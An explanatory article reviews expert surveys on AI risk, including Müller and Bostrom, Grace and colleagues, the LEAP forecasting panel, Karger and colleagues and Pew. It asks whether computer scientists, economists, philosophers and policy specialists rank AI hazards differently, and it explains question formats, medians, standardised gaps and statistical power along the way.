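# Survey evidence on how experts' rankings of AI risks differ by academic field

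## What counts as a field and what counts as a risk ranking

Expert surveys on AI risk ask people who specialize in artificial intelligence (AI) or its effects on society which harms from the technology they find most likely, most severe or most worrying. An early example is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) list among the forerunners of their own poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Michie asked 67 computer scientists, among other things, how great they thought the risk was of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Later surveys have also included economists, philosophers, policy specialists and security experts, so researchers can now study how much experts' rankings of AI risks depend on their academic field, and whether specialists rank the hazard they study above the others.

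Risk rankings matter to anyone who has to divide a limited budget among many dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites two standards that call for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology says in its AI Risk Management Framework that organisations must triage, because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises managers to order risks by likelihood times impact and to allocate effort in proportion. Many AI hazards have little record of past cases from which to estimate likelihood, so organisations rely on expert opinion. If economists and computer scientists would give different estimates, a ministry's or bank's priorities depend partly on which experts the pollsters invited.

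### Field and its substitutes

A field is a respondent's academic discipline, such as economics, philosophy or computer science. A subfield is a research area within AI, such as computer vision, language processing or AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm). The two are easy to confuse because people in the industry speak of "the safety field", but an economist and a computer scientist can both do safety research.

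Müller and Bostrom asked respondents "What is your main home academic discipline?" and gave eight options. Because the question asks for a "home" discipline, respondents settle most doubtful cases themselves. Someone with a doctorate in physics who now publishes only on machine learning, for example, chooses between the two. Two people with the same career might choose differently, but it is hard to see who could judge better. Of the 170 answers, 107 were computer science, 20 philosophy, 14 psychology and cognitive science, and 10 mathematics and physics, and no other option had more than 9. An average over the whole sample therefore mostly reflects the answers of computer scientists.

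Most survey teams record something other than discipline. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, recorded subfield by asking respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, recorded whether respondents worked for a university or research organisation, a firm, or the public sector. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people what they were currently working on and offered academic research, industry work and AI safety as answers, which comes closest to job role. Saeri and colleagues recorded self-declared expertise by having their experts tick the hazards they knew about from a list of 24. The 272 experts in that study claimed more than eight kinds of expertise each on average, so their answers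 cannot sort them into separate groups as a single home discipline would.

Another substitute for academic field is how closely an expert's specialism relates to the question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about human extinction and similar catastrophes, the organisers distinguished specialists in AI, specialists in extinction risk generally, and experts from outside the domain. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a write-up of some of the tournament's AI questions, uses "expert" for all three groups because too few AI specialists answered.

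If a laboratory employs a philosopher as a safety researcher, her field is still philosophy, and AI safety is her subfield. She would tick only "Philosophy" on Müller and Bostrom's form and only "AI safety researcher" on Severin Field's. If safety researchers in a survey like the second answered differently from academics, nobody could tell whether their work, training or employer explained the difference.

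An economist at an AI company counts here as an economist, regardless of employer. This distinction matters in the best-known attempt to compare disciplines, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It is the white paper of LEAP, a forecasting panel in which a fixed group of people repeatedly give probabilities for events whose outcomes can later be checked. LEAP's experts fall into four groups: computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists. Computer science and economics are disciplines, but "industry" describes an employer, and "policy" describes a line of work that lawyers, political scientists and engineers all go into. The company economist therefore fits two of the groups. If the organisers put such people under industry, the remaining economists are mostly academics, and a difference between the two groups mixes the effects of discipline and employer.

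"AI ethicist" is even harder to assign to a field. Ethics is a branch of philosophy, but many people who work on the ethics of AI trained in law, sociology or computer science. The term describes their topic, while their field is their home discipline. A survey that offers "ethics" as an option without asking about discipline therefore records respondents' topics rather than their fields.

### From answers to an order

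A risk ranking is an ordering of AI hazards derived from survey answers. To produce one, researchers decide what question to ask, how to turn the answers into one score per hazard, and which hazards to list separately. Surveys differ most in the question they ask, and five question formats are common.

The most open question format asks respondents to name a single worry in free text. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. A hazard's score is its top-concern share, the percentage of respondents who name it as their main worry or one of their main worries. Respondents answer in their own words, but the ranking depends a good deal on how the researchers define the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues kept "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" and "uncritical use" separate.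 If they had merged the four, the combined category would have ranked higher than any of them did separately, with the same answers.

When experts choose from a list, researchers don't have to sort the answers into categories, but the results depend on who wrote the list. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to pick the three most concerning of 24 hazards over the next five years, so a hazard's score is again the share of experts who named it a top concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also used a list, taken from an Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, and hazards missing from that list could not score at all. The same people also answered a free-text question, and the leading categories in their answers differed from the leading items on the list.

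Severity ratings have respondents judge each hazard separately, so they can rate every hazard as grave, or none. The simplest version is a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues instead had each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), where catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Hazards can then be ranked by average severity or by the chance of catastrophe, and the two rankings can differ. If an expert thinks hazard X is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic, and hazard Y is certain to be severe (4), then Y ranks first by average severity (4 against 3), but X ranks first by the chance of catastrophe (50 per cent against zero). Grace and colleagues had respondents rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. They acknowledge that this wording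 is ambiguous, because a scenario may deserve concern because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

Some surveys ask respondents for the probability that a defined event will happen, perhaps by a given date. These probabilities support a ranking only if the researchers ask about several hazards with the same date and the same threshold of harm, since a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths and a one-in-ten chance of extinction are not equal risks. The answers also depend on wording, even though they look exact. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and another for the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would do so. The second probability should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the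 ways AI could cause such an outcome. But the median answer was 5 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second.

On an agreement scale, people mark how strongly they agree with a statement, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers give a ranking of risks when the statements repeat one sentence with a different hazard each time ("I worry about disinformation", "I worry about job losses"). Severin Field's survey used nine statements, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The nine statements don't follow that pattern, so the answers show how worried a person is about advanced AI but not whether that person worries more about something else.

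An invented example shows how much the format matters. Five experts, A to E, rate the severity of three hazards from 1 to 5. Each also names one main worry, which is always the hazard they rated highest.

| Hazard | A | B | C | D | E | Experts naming it | Mean severity | Median severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Disinformation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
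| Job losses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |

When hazards are ranked by how many experts name each as their main worry, loss of control comes first, followed by job losses and disinformation. When they are ranked by mean severity, disinformation comes first, followed by loss of control and job losses. Nobody names disinformation as their main worry, but it has the highest mean because everyone thinks it fairly bad. Both rankings are valid, but the first favors hazards that some experts put above everything else, while the second favors hazards that nobody dismisses.

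If A, B and C are computer scientists and D and E are economists, replacing one computer scientist with a third economist who gives the same answers as the other two makes job losses the most common main worry. Disinformation still has the highest mean severity. The mix of fields can therefore change the top risk in one format but not in the other, which is a reason to check the question format before interpreting a difference between two surveys.

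A hazard's rank can differ between questions in the same survey. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth of 24 when experts chose three hazards and twentieth when they rated severity. The question format may not fully explain this gap, because everybody answered the choice question but only those who claimed expertise in a hazard rated its severity.

### Median, standard deviation and standardised gap

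The mean is the ordinary average. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, so half the respondents gave a lower figure and half a higher one. The two differ when a few people give extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081. A handful of very late dates made the mean about four decades later than the median, and no answer could be early enough to offset them. For years and probabilities, the median is usually the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks.

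The standard deviation measures how far individual answers lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the invented table, everybody gave disinformation a 4, so its standard deviation is zero. Loss of control has a mean of 3.4, but none of the five experts gave a score close to that, and its standard deviation is about 2, nearly the largest possible on a five-point scale. Standard deviations ranged from 1.03 to 1.32 points across Severin Field's nine statements. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points on the broad extinction question of Grace and colleagues.

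A standardised gap puts a difference between two groups on that footing. It is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers:

standardised gap = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

If economists averaged 3.6 and computer scientists 3.0 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standardised gap would be 0.5. If they stood 12 points apart on a probability question with a standard deviation of 23, it would be 0.52, so the two disagreements are about equally large relative to the variation among individuals. Where answers in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, a gap of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen member of the higher group gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 64 times in 100. At 0.2 it is about 56 times, so two fields can differ on average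 while their answers overlap almost entirely.

The measure divides by the standard deviation, so outliers can distort it. In Müller and Bostrom's question about years, a few very late dates pushed the standard deviation up to 153 years. Two groups whose means were ten years apart would have a standardised gap of 0.07, which looks like agreement but mostly reflects the outliers.

A small standardised gap can still be statistically significant. A significance test checks whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference, and the result depends heavily on the number of respondents. A difference of two percentage points can be significant among the 4,260 people in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, while a large gap among 30 people may not be.

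### What the main surveys recorded

The table lists the main surveys relevant to differences by field. LEAP's numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

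| Survey | Published (fielded) | Respondents | Field, or what stood in for it | Results by field? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2016 (2012–13) | 170 | Home academic discipline, eight options | No; by the four groups invited |
| Grace and colleagues | 2024 (2023) | 2,778 | Area of AI worked in longest | No; by academia or industry, region, and thought given to the subject |
| Field | 2025 | 111 | Current work: academic, industry, AI safety, other | No; by current work |
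| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | 2025 (monthly) | Over 330 experts, 60 superforecasters | Computer science, AI industry, economics, policy | Partly; two of the four groups are disciplines |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2026 (2024) | 4,260 | Type of employer | No; by employer and gender |
| Saeri and colleagues | 2026 (2025) | 272 | Type of organisation; self-declared expertise in 24 hazards | No; whole panel |

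Only LEAP publishes results split even partly by discipline. Even the two largest surveys drew their respondents from people who had published AI papers, so most of them probably share a discipline. O'Donovan and colleagues mention three similar surveys, which covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2,352 AI scientists polled by Bao and colleagues, and 1,013 "AI experts" polled by the Pew Research Center. Bao and colleagues and Pew compared experts with the general public rather than comparing experts in different fields.

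Müller and Bostrom's survey is unusual because it asked for respondents' disciplines but reported the results by invited group. The groups are a poor substitute for discipline. One consisted of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 43 of them replied, but only 20 respondents in the whole survey gave philosophy as their home discipline, so at least 23 of the 43 belonged to other fields. Müller and Bostrom put their raw data online, which should let others sort the answers by discipline, though the numbers are small for that purpose. If answers to a probability question varied as much as those in Grace and colleagues' survey, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the average answers of 20 philosophers and 107 computer scientists would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual level.

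## Computer scientists, economists and policy specialists on the same questions

A raw field gap is the difference between two fields' average answers, not adjusted for other differences between the respondents. If computer scientists put the chance of an event at 40 per cent on average and economists put it at 30 per cent, the raw gap is ten percentage points, even if the economists are older or live in different countries. Both fields have to answer the same question, because wording alone can change answers a lot, as it did in Grace and colleagues' questions about extinction.

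The LEAP forecasting panel comes closest to a clean comparison because computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists all get questions with the same wording, background figures and rules for judging outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and sends panellists five or six questions about once a month.

### How the institute chose and grouped its experts

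The organisers explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited people largely by prominence. The computer scientists they approached were heavily cited AI authors of different ages and researchers with top-rated papers at the main machine learning conferences. The economists were well-cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. For industry they looked for contributors to leading models and staff of heavily funded AI companies, and for policy, researchers at think tanks and similar institutes. Invitees could also recommend other people.

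By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. Fewer answered any single wave, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) shows.

| Group | Completed at least one of three waves | Answered Wave 2 (Aug–Sept 2025) | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 41 professors; median of 7,100 citations |
| AI industry | 76 | 57 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia; median of 9,100 citations |
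| Economists | 68 | 60 | 54 professors; median of 2,200 citations |
| AI policy | 119 | 97 | 75 at 17 organisations, among them Brookings and RAND |

The industry group has a higher median citation count than the computer scientists, probably because the organisers assign people to groups by the main affiliation they give when they join. A much-cited computer scientist who now works at an AI company is therefore counted in the industry group, and an economist at an AI company would be counted there rather than with the economists. The organisers had citation data for only 59 per cent of the industry group, so its median may be overstated.

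For quantities, such as the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, each panellist gives three quantile forecasts, which are the values the panellist thinks the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of falling below. The median answers for working hours were 9, 18 and 28 per cent. The more certain a panellist is, the closer together the three numbers are. For yes-or-no events, each panellist gives a single probability.

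The institute pays experts up to 2,000 dollars a year, plus prizes for accuracy calculated with scoring rules that reward people for stating what they really believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. That is much more care than people give most opinion polls, so hurried answers are unlikely to have obscured differences between the groups.

### Few significant differences in the first three waves

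The organisers compared the groups on the 14 questions from the first three waves for which a higher or lower answer clearly means faster AI progress. Many of these covered several dates and percentiles, so together they produced 68 forecasts. The four groups form six pairs, which gave 408 comparisons. For each one the organisers ran a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's answers rank higher than would usually happen by chance. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in 32 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent.

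If the four groups held identical views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be significant by chance. The organisers consider the actual number, 32, close enough to that, and see no systematic differences between the groups. They add that this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people who work at AI companies are enthusiastic.

The 32 significant results are 12 more than the 20 expected by chance, but this surplus doesn't prove much because the comparisons are far from independent. An expert who expects many self-driving taxis in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030 too, and each expert supplies the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. One accidental difference between two groups can therefore produce several significant results at once. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a count that high only about once in a hundred tries.

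The organisers plot each group's median forecasts on a chart, and the institute's website has more detail. Tables under each question in its Wave 2 report give results and significance tests by expert category. One question in that wave was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Forecasts were similar across the categories, but individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at 30 per cent or less and another quarter at 81 per cent or more.

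### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The organisers also worked out how much of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. The method treats every expert's forecast as a spread of possible outcomes, with an average and a standard deviation, and pools all the spreads into one. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, then splits the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the pool into two parts:

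total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' averages

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10 per cent of working hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10. The uncertainty within experts is the average of their variances, 25 and 100, which is 62.5. The disagreement between them is the variance of their expected values, which is 100 because each lies 10 points from the midpoint of 20. The total is 162.5, of which 38 per cent is uncertainty within experts and 62 per cent is disagreement between them.

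Across all the LEAP questions that allow this calculation, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation and individual experts' own uncertainty for 49 per cent. Disagreement accounted for 59 per cent on the question of what share of drug sales in 2030 will come from drugs discovered with AI, and 47 per cent on what share of ride-hailing trips self-driving cars will provide that year.

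Any gap between fields can only be part of the 51 per cent, and even a sizeable gap would account for very little of it. If two equally large groups differ by half a standard deviation, the difference explains about 6 per cent of the variance in individual answers, or about 3 per cent of the total here. Nearly all the disagreement would still be between people in the same field. So the organisers may well be right when they say they find no evidence that an expert's domain explains the disagreement, but economists and computer scientists could still differ by a useful amount on average.

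### How large a gap the panel could detect

Whether the panel could find such a gap depends mostly on the number of people in each group. The standardised gap varies from one sample to the next, and for small and moderate gaps its standard error is roughly

standard error = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 60 people in each, this is √(2/60), or 0.18. A gap becomes significant at the 5 per cent level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.36. But if the true gap were exactly 0.36, about half of all samples would show a smaller one by chance. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.51. (The Mann–Whitney test is about as sensitive as this when answers roughly follow a bell curve.)

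| True standardised gap between two groups of 60 | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

The pooled forecasts on working hours in 2030 had a standard deviation of 22 points, and disagreement between experts accounted for 47 per cent of the variance, so the standard deviation of individual experts' forecasts was about 15 points. Half of that is 7.5 points, compared with a median forecast of 18 per cent. If computer scientists generally expected 20 per cent and economists 16, a survey of this size would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten.

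The organisers acknowledge that their group comparisons have less statistical power than those for the whole panel. Still, the results rule out typical differences of half a standard deviation between groups, which would have made roughly three-quarters of the 408 comparisons significant. The actual rate of 7.8 per cent is about what one would expect if every pair of groups differed by slightly less than 0.1 standard deviations, which would hardly matter. The rate would be similar if the groups agreed on almost everything but differed a lot in about 15 comparisons, and then it would matter which ones.

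Only one of the six pairs, computer scientists and economists, compares two academic fields, and it accounts for 68 of the 408 comparisons. The count of 32 covers all six pairs together. Sorting people by employer could also shrink the gap between computer scientists and economists. If people at AI companies expect faster progress than academics do, moving them out of the computer science group leaves computer scientists whose views are closer to those of economists.

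Some of the questions may have made the groups' answers more similar, because they asked economists and computer scientists alike to predict the opinion of the whole panel. One asked what share of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and another asked what share would agree that AI systems still had certain cognitive limitations. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a question of this type was criticised in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

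The biggest limitation for a study of risk is that the 14 questions were about capability and adoption, and two experts who expect the same capabilities by 2030 can still disagree about whether those capabilities will cause harm. The questions covered topics such as scores on a mathematics benchmark, private investment in AI, electricity use and AI companions. In the first three waves, the question closest to harm was about the number of white-collar jobs, and the organisers left employment out of the group comparison because it's unclear whether more or fewer jobs would mean faster AI progress.

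### The risk questions of Wave 9

The panel's opinions have changed since those first waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that Wave 8, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Economists and computer scientists may not have changed their views by the same amount, so a comparison from 2025 may already be out of date.

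Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt directly with harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panellists' estimates of the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public.

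Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These answers are the closest thing to a risk ranking in Wave 9, because the other questions differ in the dates and harms they cover.

For several questions, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

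| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts who were given no scenario put the probability of catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Even in the slow scenario, experts expect cybercrime losses to more than double from the nearly 21 billion dollars the FBI reported for 2025.

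The question on democracy was about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that rates countries' political systems, currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25 per cent chance that two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same.

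Fields would naturally differ on questions like these, since many computer scientists know how attacks on software work, while the decline of democracies is a subject for political scientists, who in LEAP would mostly belong to the policy group. But the institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only one figure for all experts, although its Wave 2 report has tables by expert category. Medians for the whole panel can't show whether the groups agreed. If computer scientists and economists gave median answers of 75 and 50 per cent to the question about a major harm event, the median for all experts could be 62.

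Even results split by group would need cautious reading. Grace and colleagues found a standard deviation of 23 points in answers about extinction risk. With that much spread, two groups of 60 would have to differ by about 12 points to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the expert groups' accuracy as questions resolve, which would at least show whether one field's forecasts deserve more weight than another's.

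### Economists and AI specialists on the economy

A second study from the same institute covers a common worry about AI, the loss of work and income. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals between October 2025 and February 2026, asking all three groups the same questions about the US economy. The survey took eight hours on average. Their definition of an economist is closer to an academic field than LEAP's because it requires a doctorate in economics or a related subject and work as an economist, but they state that an economist at an AI company can qualify.

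Karger and colleagues mostly merge the industry and policy professionals into one group of 52 "AI experts". Many of them may have trained in computer science, but "industry" and "policy" are not academic disciplines, so the gap is between economists and people who work on AI.

Economists and AI experts gave similar forecasts when they weren't asked to assume a particular rate of AI progress. Both groups had a median forecast of 2.5 per cent for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) in the five years to 2030. For the late 2040s, the economists forecast 2.5 per cent and the AI experts 3.0 per cent. Their forecasts differed more when the researchers asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

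| Median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Recent figure | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 63% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 80% | 80% |

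The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists, but also more unemployment and a smaller share of output for workers, so neither group is clearly more optimistic. The two groups nearly agree on wealth inequality and on the share of adults in work or looking for it.

For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, the median was 3.3 per cent among economists and 3.7 among AI experts. This gap is small compared with the differences between individual economists, the middle half of whom gave answers from 2.9 to 4.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the gap between the fields is about a third of a standard deviation. With 69 and 52 people, only a gap of about half a standard deviation or more would be reliably detectable.

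The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts of growth by 2050 is much larger, at 1.8 percentage points, but the ranges overlap considerably. The median economist saw a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent. For AI experts, those thresholds were 2.3 and 9.3 per cent. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups are small relative to disagreement within them.

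The economists' written explanations suggest why they expect less. They most often wrote that new technology spreads slowly, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. People who work at AI companies may know about these obstacles but give them less weight. The survey cannot show whether this would be due to their training, their job or the sort of person who takes such work.

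AI experts and economists differed more about policy than about many of the forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked whether the government should guarantee a job to every adult who wants one, and 34.6 per cent of AI experts said yes, against 13.7 per cent of economists. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the survey asked about six policies, which raises the odds that at least one would show a large difference by chance. Support for retraining displaced workers was almost the same, at 69.2 per cent of AI experts and 71.8 per cent of economists.

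Karger and colleagues also asked what economists disagree about with one another. Two economists might forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about what it would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that disagreement over AI's economic effects comes mainly from different views of the technology's progress.

To test this, the researchers split the variance of the forecasts twice, once between and within scenarios and once between and within forecasters. The economists' results for growth up to 2030 were as follows.

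| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists that involves the scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty, and almost all the rest comes from disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI. The pattern was the same for the share of adults in work or looking for it in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios made up 39.7 per cent of the variance and disagreement involving the scenarios 0.2 per cent. Uncertainty accounts for a larger share here than in LEAP's split of 49 to 51, probably because economists have decades of growth figures to start from and nobody has such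 a record for AI-discovered drugs.

The researchers concede that their scenarios bundle many abilities together, so two economists who both imagine "rapid progress" may be picturing different AI systems. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. They argue that this effect is small because, in the written explanations, people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They also dropped between 11 and 21 per cent of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because the numbers were inconsistent with each other.

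Another reason for caution in applying the result to other fields is that the scenarios can only account for much of the variance if forecasts change a lot between them, and the economists' forecasts didn't. Their median for growth up to 2030 rose from 2.0 per cent under slow progress to 3.3 under rapid progress, while the standard deviation of the pooled forecasts was 1.5 points. AI experts changed their forecasts more, at least over the longer term. Their median for growth in the late 2040s rose from 3.0 per cent with no scenario to 5.3 under rapid progress, while the economists' rose from 2.5 to 3.5. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve could therefore matter more among AI experts than among economists.

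## Ethicists, philosophers and security specialists in mixed surveys

Karger and colleagues deliberately recruited 69 economists, which let them compare economists with AI experts. There is far less published evidence on philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and security specialists. Müller and Bostrom counted 20 philosophers among their respondents. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, counted 14 experts on discrimination and bias, and 20 on either critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither team published how these people ranked hazards, and neither offered law as a category. LEAP's policy group probably includes some lawyers, but it mixes them with people from many other fields.

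### The groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. In one question, respondents assumed that machines will at some point be able to do most human professions and divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The question covers only the overall outcome, so the answers show how worried respondents were but not how they ranked specific risks.

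| Group invited | Replies | Mean probability of "extremely bad" | "Bad" and "extremely bad" together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 35% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities) | 72 of 111 | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 19% |
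| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 31% |

Müller and Bostrom call the two conference groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", and note the difference between them. The group from the general intelligence conferences gave the highest probability of catastrophe, and Müller and Bostrom say that the vast majority of those people do technical work, so the difference doesn't show that philosophers are more worried than engineers.

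Philosophers can also explain very little of the gap between the groups. The two conference groups gave 115 of the replies and put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 22 per cent on average, against 7 per cent for the other two groups, the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. Even if all 20 philosophers were in the conference groups and everyone else there answered 7 per cent, the philosophers would have had to answer about 92 per cent on average to produce the gap.

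The groups also differ in other ways. People who travel to a conference on general intelligence already think the subject deserves their time, and some of the Oxford participants came for a meeting specifically on its impacts and risks. The Greek association's members belong to one country's research community. The most-cited authors are older than the average academic, and many work in the United States. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking, while most of the others probably did not. Müller and Bostrom counted people who belonged to more than one group once in each, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer people.

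Testing for a difference between disciplines would require comparing philosophers with computer scientists who attended the same conference. But at most 20 participants from the philosophy conference were philosophers. If answers varied as much as Grace and colleagues found, the philosophers would have to differ from the other 23 participants by about 14 points for the result to be statistically significant.

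Even that comparison would miss some philosophers. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known philosophical critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 11 people from that conference and 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied, and got three more answers, too few to tell whether sceptics were less likely to respond.

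### Broad polls without a question on discipline

A more recent poll had a better chance of reaching ethicists and policy specialists. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States between August and October 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They compiled a list of 8,377 authors and speakers at 21 conferences, 12 per cent of whom completed the survey. Some of the conferences were large technical meetings, such as NeurIPS, and others were trade events for businesses. At least five dealt mainly with ethics, fairness or policy, including the conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency and one on government policy and law at the University of Missouri.

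Respondents rated how concerned they were about each of seven hazards on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The percentages below are the shares who chose either of the two highest answers.

| Hazard | Extremely or very concerned |
|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information by AI | 59% |
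| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 37% |
| Job losses | 25% |

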